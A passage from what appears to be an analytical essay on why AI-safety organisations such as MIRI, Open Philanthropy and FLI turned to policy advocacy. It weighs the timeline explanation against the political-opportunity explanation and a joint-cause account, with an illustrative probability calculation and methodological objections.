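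It also affects the worked example, which treated the size of the opening in 2015–2017 as a separate fact about Washington. If governments rarely offer a wide opening while most experts think the danger is decades away, a full-sized opening was unlikely from the start. That would be another reason to use the top of the table and treat the comparison as weak evidence.

### The case for the timeline explanation

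Someone who thinks that timelines drove the policy turn can point first to MIRI's advice against broad regulation in 2016. Neglect by officials can't explain that advice, because the White House had asked for comments. Open Philanthropy's main forecaster shortened her timelines before ChatGPT was released, and eight months later one of its policy staff published a list of proposed restrictions. When officials in Washington stopped listening in 2025, the organisations kept working, as people would if they believed time was short.

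This explanation also accounts for how severe the demands became. A better reception might lead an organisation to ask for more of what it already wanted, such as research funding, but it less easily explains why FLI went from asking for research to asking for a moratorium.

The policy turn is hard to attribute to short timelines, because MIRI, the organisation that explained its turn most fully, already had short timelines before it turned and mostly gave other reasons. If short timelines had been enough, MIRI should have turned earlier. A defender of the timelines explanation can reply that the models of 2023 made some of MIRI's staff more worried that dangerous AI was close.

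### The case for the opportunity explanation

The opportunity explanation best accounts for the timing. FLI published its pause letter four months after ChatGPT's release, and MIRI changed its strategy after seeing how people responded to Yudkowsky's interviews and articles. The largest effort came in 2026, when voters were angry and Congress was considering bills, although the safety organisations' timelines had been short for years. Industry donors, who were not motivated by fear of extinction, became involved the same year. On this view, the organisations stayed out of politics in 2015–2017 because there was no realistic chance of a law, and attention from famous people did little to change that.

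Supporters can also explain why policy work persisted in 2025. Whittlestone advised people to have blueprints ready because some incident might soon revive political interest, and events in 2026 proved her right. Organisations that expect another chance to influence policy within a year or two have good reason to keep their policy staff, even if the current government ignores them.

But this explanation does not easily account for Karnofsky's fear in 2016 that governments would regulate too early. Open Philanthropy first had to change its mind about whether regulation was desirable, and more willing officials alone could not have caused that. Something else also had to change, such as its timeline, the quality of the proposals or the abilities of the AI systems a law would cover.

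### The case for needing both

Perhaps neither short timelines nor a wide opening was enough alone. Sekhon illustrates this kind of joint cause with permanganate and oxalic acid, which produce carbon dioxide only when mixed. The two most active periods, 2023–2024 and 2026, are the only two that combined short timelines with a wide opening.

A plausible reason why the two might work together is that campaigning early does lasting damage to the cause, as Leicht argues. He says that a rule burdens companies at once but brings its benefits later, so trying to pass one early creates organised opponents, and that warnings that seem exaggerated make later ones less credible. He gives the example of advocates who stressed AI's role in designing pathogens and then lost credibility when early tests suggested that the danger was still limited.

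Suppose, again only as an illustration, that every opening offers a 10% chance of a good law, but that pushing now halves that chance at each later opening. An organisation that expects three more openings after this one before dangerous AI arrives has a 27% chance of eventual success if it waits and a 23% chance if it pushes now, so it should wait. An organisation that expects only a 50% chance of one more opening has a 5% chance of success if it waits and a 12% chance if it pushes now, so it should push. If there is no opening now, neither gains anything by pushing. The organisation therefore campaigns only when its timeline is short and governments are listening, even though it always wants a good law.

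This calculation depends on whether people expect a warning before advanced AI arrives, as well as when they expect it to arrive. Leicht concedes that his argument for patience is weaker if dangerous abilities appear suddenly, without smaller accidents to warn people first. Someone who expects advanced AI in 30 years, but with no clear warning, might also think that the present political opening is the last useful one. Yudkowsky held a similar view in 2017, but because he expected no political opening at all, it led him to technical research.

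The main objection is that an explanation with two conditions fits these few periods too easily. In 2023 and 2026 the organisations also had ready proposals, experienced staff and a lot of money, so the evidence supports the claim that all five conditions were necessary just as well as the claim that the original two were. The continued effort of 2025 does not fit the explanation unless state legislatures or the hope of a future opening count as an opportunity, and if they do, it is hard to imagine a year without an opportunity.

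Different organisations may also have turned to policy for different reasons. The political scientists Mahoney and Goertz treat the idea that several paths can lead to the same outcome as a core idea of qualitative research. MIRI had lost hope in its research, Muehlhauser found it easier to tell which policies would help, and Brundage did not have to change his mind. If each took a separate path into policy, there may be no single pair of causes that explains them all, and a shorter timeline could have been decisive for one organisation and irrelevant to another.
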